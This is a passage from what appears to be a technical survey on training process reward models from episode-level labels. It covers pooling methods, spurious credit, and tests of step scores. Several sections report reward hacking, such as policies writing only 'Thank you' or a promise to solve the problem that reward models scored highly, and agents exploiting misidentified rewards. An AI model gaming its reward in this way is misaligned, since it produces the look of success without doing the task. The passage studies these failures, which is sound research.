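Maximum pooling makes this worse because it corrects only the highest-scoring prefix in each chain. Failing chains push that prefix's score up, and passing chains push it down. Once the last prefix usually scores highest in failing chains, earlier prefixes are rarely pushed up, but passing chains still push them down whenever one of them scores highest. Jia and colleagues examined 1,024 failing chains after training and found that the average score stayed near zero at all early positions and rose sharply at the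 end. The model's ability to locate errors had improved at first and then collapsed.

### Softmax-weighted-sum pooling

Their replacement is a weighted average in which higher scores get larger weights:

$$\hat p = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{p_j/\alpha}} .$$

The constant $\alpha$ is the temperature. As it approaches 0, the formula approaches the maximum, and for very large $\alpha$ it approaches the plain average. Every prefix keeps some weight, so scoring only the last one is no longer free. These are the predictions for a failing five-step chain:

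| Scores for the five prefixes | Maximum | $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 (only the last) | 1 | 0.974 | 0.405 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 (the true labels) | 1 | 0.996 | 0.803 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 (everything wrong) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Since the chain failed, the prediction should be 1. At $\alpha = 1$, the collapsed scores fit badly, so training strongly pushes earlier scores up. But the true labels don't fit perfectly either, and scoring the first two prefixes as wrong improves the fit. Passing chains discourage this error because they contain the same prefixes or similar ones. At $\alpha = 0.2$, scoring sound prefixes as wrong barely improves the fit, but most of the penalty for collapsing is gone too.

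### What the consistency theorem covers

Jia and colleagues prove that the true prefix labels are the unique optimum of training if the temperature is low enough. They also prove that a model's scores approach the true labels as its expected loss approaches the minimum. Both proofs assume that every sound prefix has at least some minimum chance of ending in a pass (the M-Assumption).

The proof also shows what counts as low enough. If chains have at most $N$ prefixes and $u$ is the solution of $u e^u = (N-1)/e$, the temperature must satisfy

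$$\alpha < \frac{1}{2(u+1)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\log\big(\alpha(2u+1)\big) + M \log(1 - \alpha u) > 0 .$$

The first condition keeps $\alpha$ below 0.5 for chains of any length. With 20 prefixes and $M = 9$, which corresponds to a 10% chance of success from every sound prefix, the second condition requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.08. With $M = 68$, the limit is about 0.02.

The main experiments use $\alpha = 1$, which doesn't meet the proof's conditions. Those conditions may not be necessary, but a small example shows that the guarantee can fail at $\alpha = 1$. Suppose every chain has two steps, the first always correct and the second correct 10% of the time. At $\alpha = 1$, the average loss is 0.28 if the model gives the true labels and 0.13 if it also labels the first step wrong. Minimizing the loss would therefore lead the model to label a correct step wrong, even with unlimited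 data. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the true labels have the lower loss, 0.006 compared with 0.50.

The theorems also assume that the verdicts follow the any-error rule, and they don't cover how much data the learner needs or whether training will find the minimum.

### Why training holds the weights fixed

The scores enter the formula twice, once directly and once through the weights. Differentiating through both gives

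$$\frac{\partial \hat p}{\partial p_i} = w_i\Big(1 - \frac{\hat p - p_i}{\alpha}\Big) .$$

This derivative is negative for any prefix whose score is more than $\alpha$ below the pooled prediction. For example, if $\alpha = 0.2$ and a failing chain has scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the pooled prediction is 0.63 and the three derivatives are −0.07, −0.07 and 1.14. Training raises the prediction for a failing chain, so it raises the third score and lowers the other two. If the first error was really at step 2, training reinforces the model's early, wrong guess that it was at step 3.

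Jia and colleagues avoid this with a stop-gradient, which treats the weights as constants when calculating the update. The derivatives are then the weights themselves, 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84, so a failing chain raises every score. In a controlled comparison, the stop-gradient improved error location from 62.5 to 64.3 on the scale described below. It leaves the loss and its minimum unchanged, but the updates no longer follow the slope of that loss, which widens the gap between the theorem and what the program does.

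### Locating the first error

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first error in a chain of reasoning. It contains about 3,400 solutions to problems from four maths datasets, which range from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad level (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). People marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the solution as correct. A model's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy at identifying the first wrong step in faulty solutions and its accuracy at recognising correct solutions, so the score is low if either accuracy is low.

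Jia and colleagues trained models on the 445,000 chains of the Math-Shepherd dataset, keeping the verdicts and discarding the Monte Carlo labels. They compared their method with implicit rewards and with four methods that use Monte Carlo estimates: Math-Shepherd, OmegaPRM, SCAN (which corrects noisy Monte Carlo labels) and PQM (which learns to rank prefixes by their chance of success). The first five columns give F1 scores for a language model with 7 billion parameters, and the last gives the average for one with 3 billion.

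| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average, 7B | Average, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit rewards | 45.2 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 25.1 | 32.5 | 30.9 |
| Math-Shepherd | 59.2 | 31.1 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 27.8 | 21.8 |
| OmegaPRM | 44.8 | 37.1 | 22.9 | 18.4 | 30.8 | 25.3 |
| SCAN | 60.6 | 33.9 | 15.0 | 6.8 | 29.1 | 25.9 |
| PQM | 55.7 | 43.9 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 30.2 |
| Softmax-weighted sum | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 | 37.6 |

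The new method has the highest average for both models. With the 7B model, though, PQM is ahead of it on OlympiadBench, and both PQM and implicit rewards are ahead of it on Omni-MATH. With the 3B model, implicit rewards lead on GSM8K, by 54.8 to 48.4.

The averages also hide how rarely the method finds errors in difficult solutions. On Omni-MATH, the 7B model correctly accepted 84.6% of the correct solutions but located the first error in only 11.3% of the faulty ones. In the rest, it picked the wrong step or none at all.

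In best-of-N selection on 500 MATH problems, the method averaged 55.2%, ahead of SCAN at 54.2% and Math-Shepherd at 53.8%. Taking the generators' most common answer gave 50.2%. The new method came first for all three generators with 32 and with 64 candidates, but not with 8. Some of its leads are small, such as 31.2% against 31.0%, a difference of one problem.

### Choosing a temperature without step labels

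Training used only verdicts, but Jia and colleagues chose the temperature using human labels of the first error in ProcessBench's MATH set. They tried 20 values from 0.1 to 2.0 with the 7B model and kept the one with the highest F1 score on that set. They explain that verdicts on held-out chains would not have helped, because predicting the verdict well doesn't show that the step scores are right.

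The comparison is still reasonably fair because implicit rewards, OmegaPRM and PQM needed a threshold for calling a step wrong, and the researchers chose these thresholds on the same MATH set. Without that set, the method's average lead over PQM at 7B falls from 2.1 points to 1.0. The 3B result is better evidence for the method. The researchers reused the temperature they had chosen for the 7B model, and the method led implicit rewards by 6.2 points on the other three sets.

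Choosing the temperature is a serious problem for a developer who has no step labels. The best value was 1.0 in the main experiments, but 0.2 and 0.03 in two others that used different data and a different model. Raising the temperature also lowered scores on GSM8K while improving them on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A high temperature makes the model mark more steps as wrong, which helps where errors are common and hurts where they are rare.

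### Results with cleaner labels

A wrong step can lead to a right answer, so verdicts on answers sometimes break the any-error rule. To avoid this problem when testing the pooling methods, Jia and colleagues took 30,000 chains from PRM800K and derived each chain's label from the human step annotations. A 4B model trained on these labels with a temperature of 0.2 had an average F1 of 64.31 on ProcessBench. Averaging the prefix scores, averaging the model's internal representations of the prefixes, and two attention methods that learn separate weights for the prefixes all gave lower scores. The F1 was also close to that of a model trained on all the step labels. The researchers don't report choosing the temperature on held-out data for this test, and values on either side of 0.2 did worse.

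They then corrupted the labels on purpose. They replaced between 5% and 20% of the correct chains with faulty ones but kept the label "correct":

| Correct chains replaced | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 64.31 | 62.43 | 62.42 | 62.81 | 61.95 |

The loss of 2.4 points at 20% is small. However, the mislabelled chains in real data aren't a random sample of faulty ones, because they contain the kinds of errors that leave the final answer intact. The same harmless-looking mistake may therefore be labelled "correct" repeatedly. The experiment also left out the opposite error, where a sound chain fails because the answer key is wrong.

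The drop is far smaller than the gap between 64.3 with these labels and 40.2 in the main 7B experiment, which suggests that random label noise of this kind is not the main cause of the gap. The two experiments also used different language models, chains and temperatures, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the verdicts.

Jia and colleagues also tested their method beyond mathematics, on MMLU-Pro-CoT, which contains chains of reasoning about law, physics, psychology and other subjects, with a correctness label on every step. They again reduced the step labels to one label per chain. Their model reached an F1 of 46.01 on held-out chains, compared with 49.45 for a model trained on the step labels. Both models rejected too many sound chains, the opposite of the weakness seen on difficult maths problems. The model trained on chain labels located the first error in 75.6%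 of faulty chains but accepted only 33.1% of sound ones. The model trained on step labels accepted only 36.4% of sound chains.

These experiments make a good case that pooling can recover most of what step labels teach, provided the any-error rule holds.

### Finding errors with no labels at all

Language models can already recognise many mistakes in reasoning, so a process reward model may learn less from its labels than its scores suggest. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, train one without labels on steps or whole chains. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and measure the probability a language model gives each sign. A step scores highly as the possible first error if the model gives high probability to a plus after every earlier step and a minus after that step.

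For example, suppose the model assigns the plus label probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 after three steps. The probability that the first error is at step 3 is then $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.504$. The probabilities for step 1, step 2 and no error are 0.1, 0.18 and 0.216.

Gadetsky and colleagues improve on this by placing several marked chains in one text, so that the judgements on earlier chains serve as examples for later ones. They then train a process reward model to propose error positions that score well together. This joint score could become very high if the model proposed the same error position for every chain, whatever the chains contained, so the researchers had to add a correction.

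A 14B model trained in this way reached F1 scores of 58.3, 52.6, 42.7 and 39.8 on the four parts of ProcessBench, an average of 48.4. The same language model averaged 37.2 when it judged each chain separately. The unsupervised model located errors better than the 7B model that Jia and colleagues had trained on verdicts, but it was also twice as large and learned from different chains. A fair test of what verdicts add would require training both methods on the same language model and chains.

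### Using step scores to train a policy

A developer can use a process reward model's scores as rewards to train the language model that writes the solutions. The usual method values a step by the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) show in *Stop Summation* that this encourages reward hacking, where a model learns to collect rewards without doing the task. They replace the sum with the minimum, a method they call min-form credit assignment. Each step up to the worst one gets the worst step's reward as its value, and every later step gets 0.

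Suppose four steps have rewards of 0.5, 0.5, −0.8 and 0.2, where negative means wrong. The two methods value them as follows:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Minimum | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

The sum gives the first step a positive value even though the solution fails. In the experiments, opening steps that only discussed the problem tended to get high rewards, and the model trained on sums learned to write these steps without solving the problem.

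In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth version that multiplies each reward by a softmax weight:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i ,$$

where $T$ is a temperature. Adding up these rewards gives the softmax-weighted sum of Jia and colleagues with the direction reversed, because here the lowest scores mark the worst steps. The purpose is different, though. Jia and colleagues use the formula to learn step scores from verdicts. Cheng and colleagues already have a reward model, which they trained on human step labels, and use the formula to train a policy with it.

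Training with the sum collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 the model's average accuracy on five maths benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%. Training with the minimum raised average accuracy to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on answer checks alone. On one benchmark, training with step rewards reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many updates.

Taking the minimum delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. After 270 updates, the model began to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", or nothing at all, and the reward model scored them highly. Cheng and colleagues blame the reward model's design, because it scores each step without information about whether anything will follow. The any-error rule would also pass an empty solution, since it contains no wrong step. Adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average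 to 53.3%.

Gadetsky and colleagues repeated this kind of training with their unsupervised model and with a supervised one that shared its architecture and training chains. When they trained a 7B maths model, the supervised model's rewards led to hacking within 50 updates, while the unsupervised model's rewards caused no visible hacking. With a 1.5B policy, the unsupervised rewards also beat answer checks by about 4 points on average. Both reward models led to hacking with a more general 7B model, and the researchers don't know exactly why theirs is more robust. They acknowledge that it may locate errors less accurately than the best supervised models and argue that this matters little for training a policy, though it would matter a good deal to a developer who wanted to know which step to fix.

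### From written reasoning to agents

These experiments use written reasoning, mostly about mathematics, and some of the methods would be hard to apply to agents that act in the world. Monte Carlo labels require the developer to retry many times from the step being labeled. That is easy with text but impossible once an agent has sent an email, unless the run takes place in a simulation that the developer can reset. Pooling over prefixes needs only the original runs, but an agent that repairs a mistake and then passes breaks the any-error rule.

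## How does credit land on the wrong steps, and what reveals it?

A model that learns step scores from episode labels learns which steps correlate with failure. A harmless step can correlate with failure almost as strongly as the error that caused the failure.

Suppose an agent books tickets in 1,000 episodes. In 200 of them it makes a real error and fails, and the other 800 pass. The agent also apologises in some episodes, usually because it has noticed that something went wrong:

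| The episode contains | Episodes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Error and apology | 180 | 180 |
| Error only | 20 | 20 |
| Apology only | 20 | 0 |
| Neither | 780 | 0 |

Of the 200 episodes with an apology, 90% fail, compared with 2.5% of the 800 without one, but the apology causes none of the failures.

The simplest way to score a step is to average the labels of the episodes it occurs in, counting a failure as 1. The error then scores 1, the apology 0.9 and a step that occurs in every episode 0.2. Average pooling does no better. Suppose every episode has ten steps, step scores must lie between 0 and 1, and training minimises the squared difference between prediction and label. If the error scored 1 and every other step 0, the model would predict only 0.1 for a failed episode, so training also raises the scores of steps that accompany the error. The best fit gives both the error and the apology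 a score of 1, and every other step about 0.14. The 180 failures with apologies raise the apology's score much more strongly than the 20 episodes with an apology but no error lower it.

The any-error rule does let us rule out the apology as a cause of failure, but only because the 20 apology-only episodes pass. The 780 episodes with neither step contain no information about apologies, and the 20 error-only failures show that errors cause failure, but apologies could cause it too. A developer who labelled a random 50 of the 1,000 episodes would have a 35% chance of missing all 20 apology-only episodes.

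Now suppose raters wrongly pass 5% of the 200 failures. That makes ten passing episodes with a real error, about nine of which also contain an apology. Under a strict reading of the any-error rule, every step in a passing episode is sound, so both the real error and the apology count as sound. If all the other steps also occur in passing episodes, no step is left that could explain the remaining 190 failures.

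The learner therefore has to allow for some exceptions. Now 5% of episodes with the error pass, compared with 14.5% of those with the apology, so a learner given the rate at which raters mislabel episodes could still tell the two steps apart. The difference is clearest in episodes that contain only one of them, where about 19 of the 20 with only the error fail and none of the 20 with only the apology do.

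Peng and Zhang (2019), in *Address Instance-level Label Prediction in Multiple Instance Learning*, prove that a learner can estimate its error rate on instances without instance labels if it knows what share of instances are harmless, and if harmless instances look the same in positive and negative bags. These conditions rule out this kind of mistake, but apologies violate the second one. In the ten-step example, apologies make up 0.25% of the steps in passing episodes, and 98% of all steps are harmless, so the method would count about 25 of the apologies among the 10,000 steps as harmless and the other 175 as errors.

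### Why accurate episode labels don't reveal the problem

Three models that predict failure whenever they flag a step would perform as follows on the original labels:

| Steps the model flags | Episode labels predicted correctly | Flagged steps that are real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors only | 100% | 100% |
| Errors and apologies | 98% | 50% |
| Apologies only | 96% | 0% |

The last model never finds an error, yet its 96% accuracy looks excellent. Testing it on new episodes from the same agent wouldn't reveal the problem, because apologies accompany errors in those episodes too.

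Flagging any step in a failed episode gives the right label for that episode, so only passing episodes can provide evidence against a model that flags apologies as bad steps. *On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets* (2014) describes this asymmetry for bags in general. Only 20 of the passing episodes contain an apology.

Choosing a model by its episode accuracy can mean picking the one that is worse at labelling steps. Peng and Zhang tested their method on images and texts grouped into bags of one to nine items. On newsgroup texts, an older method misclassified 12.6% of bags and 8.9% of items, while theirs misclassified 13.0% of bags and 8.0% of items.

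### Where spurious credit comes from

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) formalises the problem by dividing the attributes of an answer into causal ones, which determine the true reward, and spurious ones, which don't. Any weight on a spurious attribute in a learned reward is a mistake, even if it improves predictions on the training data. For episodes, such weight can arise in at least five ways.

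**Co-occurrence** can come from the agent's behaviour, as with the apology, or from how the developer collected the data. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a large box. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, a model can predict every preference from colour alone.

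**Position** helps predict whether a prefix contains an error, because errors accumulate. If each step is correct with probability 0.9, the first prefix contains an error 10% of the time and the tenth 65% of the time. A model can therefore do fairly well by giving late prefixes worse scores regardless of their content. Position can also mean a place in the environment. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right and agents learned to run right instead of to get the coin.

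*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested for such effects in process reward models by altering 4,687 maths solutions in ways meant to leave their correctness unchanged. Reordering steps that didn't depend on each other lowered the correlation between the Math-Shepherd model's scores and correctness from 0.38 to 0.23. Some of that drop may have occurred because the reordering made some solutions invalid. Annotators judged 11% of the reordered solutions in a sample to be invalid. The researchers removed the ones they found, but people checked only 500 altered solutions in all.

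**Length** goes along with failure when an agent that has made a mistake takes extra steps to recover. It can also affect the score through the aggregation rule. If a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, adding $m$ steps with an average score of $\bar r_{\text{new}}$ changes the mean by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{new}} - \bar r).$$

Adding two restatements that score 0.9 to four steps that average 0.6 raises the mean to 0.7, although the solution is no better. When Shihab and colleagues added redundant steps, the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM rose by more than 10% for 47.6% of solutions. On the original solutions, this model's scores had correlated with correctness better than those of the other four models tested. With the minimum instead of the mean, extra steps couldn't raise the score unless they also changed the scores of the original steps.

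**Style** matters if successful episodes tend to be written in a certain way. Shihab and colleagues found that adding phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition" had a much smaller effect, lowering no model's correlation with correctness by more than 0.02. Style can matter far more once a policy has been trained to exploit it.

Features that reveal the outcome without causing it are often the best predictors. An agent that writes "I could not complete the booking" has almost certainly failed, so a model can predict the label from that sentence and ignore the steps that caused the failure. Using the resulting scores as rewards would discourage the agent from admitting failure.

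### Causal confusion in learned rewards

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was an early demonstration that a learned reward can predict preferences accurately and still produce a terrible policy. It used three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

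The researchers generated 324 episodes per task by replacing varying shares of an expert policy's actions with random ones. They compared every pair of episodes by true return, which gave 52,326 synthetic preferences. They trained a neural network on these preferences to predict step rewards, then trained a new agent on the predicted rewards for a million steps.

| Task | Held-out preferences predicted correctly | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
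|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the agents trained on the learned reward scored higher on it than the agents trained on the true reward, so they weren't simply bad at maximising the learned reward. In Reacher, they scored 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the agents trained on the true reward.

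The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun much faster than in any of the training episodes. High rewards in those episodes were weakly correlated with high rotation speeds, so the reward model had given speed a small positive weight. A weak correlation can therefore cause serious problems if an agent can push the feature to extremes.

In the feeding task, the spoon had nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of a shorter distance to the mouth, so the agent moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

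Tien and colleagues also found that removing irrelevant inputs such as rotation speed greatly improved results on Reacher but not on feeding, where the misused input was relevant to the task. Policies became much worse when simulated raters sometimes preferred the worse episode, even if fewer than 3% of the preferences were wrong. Accuracy on held-out preferences was again a poor predictor of policy quality, and some models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%.

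Missing information was especially harmful. In one comparison on the feeding task, agents succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model could observe the food and 4% when it couldn't. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food.

More data helped in some tasks. Increasing the number of preferences from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 0% to 1.3% in itch scratching. In a simpler running task, where the reward depends mainly on forward speed, the learned reward scored the better policy higher when trained on the largest data set. The study shows that causal confusion can persist with a large amount of data, but not that it always does.

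### What later work added

Hwang and colleagues studied a harder case, in which size and colour were perfectly correlated in training. They swapped the colours at test time and found that asking people the reason for each preference made the learned reward up to 1.5 times as accurate under such shifts.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between reward and performance in language models. They trained a small model on problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, using only a process reward model's scores. With the Skywork reward model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 while accuracy stayed below 4%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the model wrote only a sentence promising to solve the problem step by step. Low accuracy is unsurprising for a small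 model on such hard problems, but the scores should have stayed low too.

To find out how much of the Skywork gain came from style, the researchers rephrased the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score had risen from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounts for

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} \approx 43\%$$

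of the gain. The other 57% survived rephrasing, but that doesn't mean it came from better reasoning. It could come from wrong mathematics that the reward model happens to like.

### Checking step scores against step labels

The most direct test compares predicted step rewards with human step labels that the developer kept out of training. Overall accuracy is a bad measure here. In the ten-step example, a model that flags nothing labels 98% of steps correctly, and so does one that flags every error and every apology. The developer should instead measure what share of flagged steps are real errors and what share of real errors the model flags.

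This test can miss faults that appear only under a different policy. In the feeding task, a sample of the training episodes would have contained few steps with the spoon behind the head. Step labels are also expensive, and the cues that mislead the model may also mislead annotators.

*Label Stability in Multiple Instance Learning* (2017) proposes a check that needs no instance labels. A developer retrains the model on slightly different data and sees whether it flags the same instances. Disagreement suggests that the bag labels don't determine the instance labels well. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the flags are correct, because a model could wrongly flag the apology every time.

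### Editing steps and writing probe episodes

A developer can also delete or edit a step and see how the score changes. Deleting the apology from a failed booking shouldn't raise the score, because the ticket is still wrong.

Deleting one step at a time can miss misplaced credit, though. If a model uses maximum pooling and gives both the error and the apology a score of 1, removing either leaves the episode's score at 1. Adding the apology to a passing episode would expose the mistake, because that episode's score would rise to 1.

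Tiwari and colleagues edited maths questions and solutions in several ways and measured the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rephrasing should barely change the score, and it lowered scores by only 0.01 for Qwen and 0.02 for Skywork. Changing the numbers in the question but not the solution lowered them by 0.85 and 0.45. Inserting an invented assumption lowered them by 0.78 and 0.15, so Skywork's score often failed to drop, although an unused assumption doesn't always make a solution wrong.

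The rephrasing result also shows a limit of such tests. Style barely affected Skywork's scores on ordinary solutions, but rephrasing lowered them by 0.169 after a policy had trained on the scores of a smaller Skywork model. Edits can also produce episodes unlike any in the training data, so the score may change because the text is odd. These tests show only what the model's score depends on. To find out whether a step affects the real outcome, the developer has to change the step and rerun the rest of the episode.

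Hand-made probe episodes give more control. For the booking agent, a developer could write four episodes that match the rows of the first table and differ only in whether they contain the error and the apology. Early and colleagues wrote probe episodes for their Charger task in which the agent charged for the right time, charged for too long, or moved in and out of the charging zone. Their best model's hidden state followed the true charge in these episodes. Probes can test only faults that someone has thought of, and a few probes can't show how often a fault occurs.

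### Trying a different policy

Episodes from a different policy can break correlations that the developer hasn't noticed. Suppose another booking agent makes errors just as often but apologises in every episode. The model that flags only apologies predicts that every episode will fail, and its accuracy drops from 96% to 20%.

The most useful policy for testing learned rewards is often one trained on them, because training pushes it toward their errors. Tien and colleagues compared learned rewards with the true ones using EPIC, a distance that ignores differences due to shaping. In the feeding task, on the kind of data used to train the reward model, rewards learned from noisy preferences were closer to the true ones (0.136) than rewards learned from clean preferences (0.165). On data from the trained agents, the rewards learned from noisy preferences were farther from the true ones (0.164,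 compared with 0.130 for clean preferences).

A developer without the true reward can't compute these distances and needs labels for the new episodes. A drop in accuracy shows that something is wrong but not which feature is responsible, because a new policy changes many things at once. If accuracy doesn't drop, that is only mildly reassuring, because the new policy may preserve the misleading correlation.

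### Unit tests for the learning algorithm

In *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, Raff and Holt (2023) test the learning algorithm itself on synthetic data. Their basic test checks whether the algorithm respects the standard assumption. Every negative training bag contains an easily recognised bait item, so an algorithm can fit the training data either by finding the positive items or by treating any bag without bait as positive. The second method breaks the assumption, because the absence of a harmless item can't make a bag positive.

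At test time, the bait moves to the positive bags. Raff and Holt measure performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive bag above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. An algorithm fails if its AUC is above 0.5 in training and below 0.5 in testing.

| Algorithm | Training AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| mi-Net (scores items and takes the maximum) | 0.998 | 1.000 |
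| CausalMIL | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| MI-Net (combines item features before predicting) | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Attention pooling | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Transformer | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Graph neural network | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Four popular model designs learned the misleading cue perfectly and ranked every positive test bag below every negative one. The equivalent for episodes would be a model that predicts failure because a customary greeting is missing.

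In another of their tests, which is relevant to length, a bag is positive only if it contains two different kinds of item. The negative test bags contain 35 to 40 copies of one kind instead of the one or two seen in training. The graph neural network's AUC again fell from near 1 to 0, which suggests it had learned to count items instead of checking for both kinds.

Raff and Holt stress that passing a test doesn't certify an algorithm. One method ignores the standard assumption and copies each bag's label to all its items, yet it passed the basic test with an AUC of 0.998. Maximum pooling also passed, but it collapsed onto the last prefix when Jia and colleagues used it on chains of reasoning.

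The basic test also wouldn't catch the apology problem. Both the test's bait and the apology are harmless, but the bait occurs only in negative training bags, while the apology occurs mostly in failed episodes, which are the positive bags. An algorithm can satisfy the standard assumption and still flag the apology. To test for that, a developer would have to put a second bait in most of the positive training bags and move it to the negative ones at test time.

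## Do attention weights show which step earned the label?

Attention pooling, one of the designs that failed Raff and Holt's basic test, is still attractive because it produces a number for every step alongside its prediction. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed it as a trainable replacement for fixed rules such as the maximum and the average. A network first turns each step into an embedding $h_t$. The model then takes a weighted average of the embeddings and makes a single prediction from the result:

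$$z = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t h_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp\{w^\top \tanh(V h_t)\}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} \exp\{w^\top \tanh(V h_j)\}}, \qquad \hat y = g(z).$$

Training adjusts $w$, $V$ and the final classifier $g$ together. The exponentials make every weight $a_t$ positive, and the division makes the weights sum to 1. If the expression inside the exponential equals 0, 0 and 2 for three successive steps, the third step gets about 79% of the weight.

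A large weight is meant to mark the step responsible for the label. Ilse and colleagues say that in a positive bag, high weights should ideally go to the positive instances, and they treat the weights as a proxy for instance scores. In one of their tests, a bag of handwritten digits was positive if it contained a 9. They show a positive bag of 13 digits in which the weights correctly highlight every 9.

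They also classified 100 images of colon tissue, where a bag was positive if it contained at least one nucleus of a certain type. Attention pooling classified 90.4% of images correctly, compared with 86.0% for a plain average of the embeddings. The evidence that the weights pick out the right nuclei is a few heat maps that resemble the true pattern. The researchers could have scored the weights against the data set's class labels for 22,444 nuclei, but they report scores only for whole images.

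### Different weights, same label

Suppose an episode has two steps and the label 1, and a model predicts the label as a weighted sum of step rewards, $w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$. Weights of (0.5, 0.5) with rewards of (2, 0) fit the label. So do weights of (1, 0) with a reward of 1 for the first step and any reward at all for the second:

$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 0 = 1, \qquad 1 \times 1 + 0 \times r_2 = 1 .$$

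The second step gets half the attention under equal weights, even though its reward is zero. With weights of (1, 0), the prediction would be the same whether that step's reward was 50 or −50.

More episodes help, but less than they do under the sum rule. In the earlier example with episodes AB, BC and AC, the three labels determined the rewards of A, B and C. Divide each return by two, so that the labels become averages of 1.5, 2.5 and 2, and let the model learn how much attention each kind of step gets. Several sets of rewards now fit:

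| Relative attention to A, B, C | Rewards of A, B, C | AB | BC | AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 (the truth) | 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1 : 3 : 1 | 0, 2, 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 10 : 1 : 4 | 1.6, 0.5, 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

In the last row, A gets the most attention although it is the least valuable step. Its learned reward is about three times B's, when it should be half. An episode containing only A would tell the three solutions apart, because they predict labels of 1, 0 and 1.6 for it, but a developer may not have such episodes.

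### Additive and conjunctive pooling

Attention pooling also makes only one prediction, for the whole episode. Its weights can't be negative, so they can't distinguish a step that helped from one that did harm. Two later designs address this by predicting something for each step. With $p$ for the classifier, the three designs are

$$\underbrace{p\Big(\sum_t a_t h_t\Big)}_{\text{attention}}, \qquad \underbrace{\sum_t p(a_t h_t)}_{\text{additive}}, \qquad \underbrace{\sum_t a_t\, p(h_t)}_{\text{conjunctive}} .$$

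Additive pooling scales each step's embedding by its attention weight, classifies it and sums the results, so the steps' contributions add up exactly to the prediction. Conjunctive pooling classifies the unscaled embedding and applies the weight afterwards, which separates how good a step looks from how much it counts towards the label.

If $p$ is linear with no constant term, all three designs give the same prediction for every episode, so the developer can't use the labels to choose between them. The designs then differ only in which number the developer uses as the step's score. The two-step example is a conjunctive model, since its weights multiply step predictions, so the conjunctive design doesn't remove the ambiguity.

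### When can a pooling method learn the steps?

Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, reach a more favourable conclusion about conjunctive pooling. They assume that a method can already learn to label bags and ask when it also learns to label instances. Let $R_{\text{bag}}$ be the expected error on bags and $R_i$ the expected error on instance $i$. For instances that may depend on each other, their central condition is that the lowest achievable errors satisfy

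$$\inf R_{\text{bag}} = \sum_i \alpha_i \inf R_i , \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1, \quad 0 \le \alpha_i \le 1 .$$

They also require that the prediction for an instance not use features of the rest of the bag. In their analysis, attention and additive pooling break this requirement because they multiply an instance's features by a weight that depends on the whole bag. Pooling embeddings without attention fails too. Pooling separate instance predictions by an average or maximum works only if the instances are independent. Conjunctive pooling is the only design they find learnable for instances in general.

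Their experiments used bags of ten handwritten digits whose labels depended on combinations, such as whether a bag contained both a 3 and a 5. They measured AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, for bags and for single digits:

| Method | AUC for bags | AUC for single digits |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 0.952 | 0.732 |
| TransMIL (repeated attention) | 0.962 | 0.537 |
| Additive pooling | 0.918 | 0.809 |
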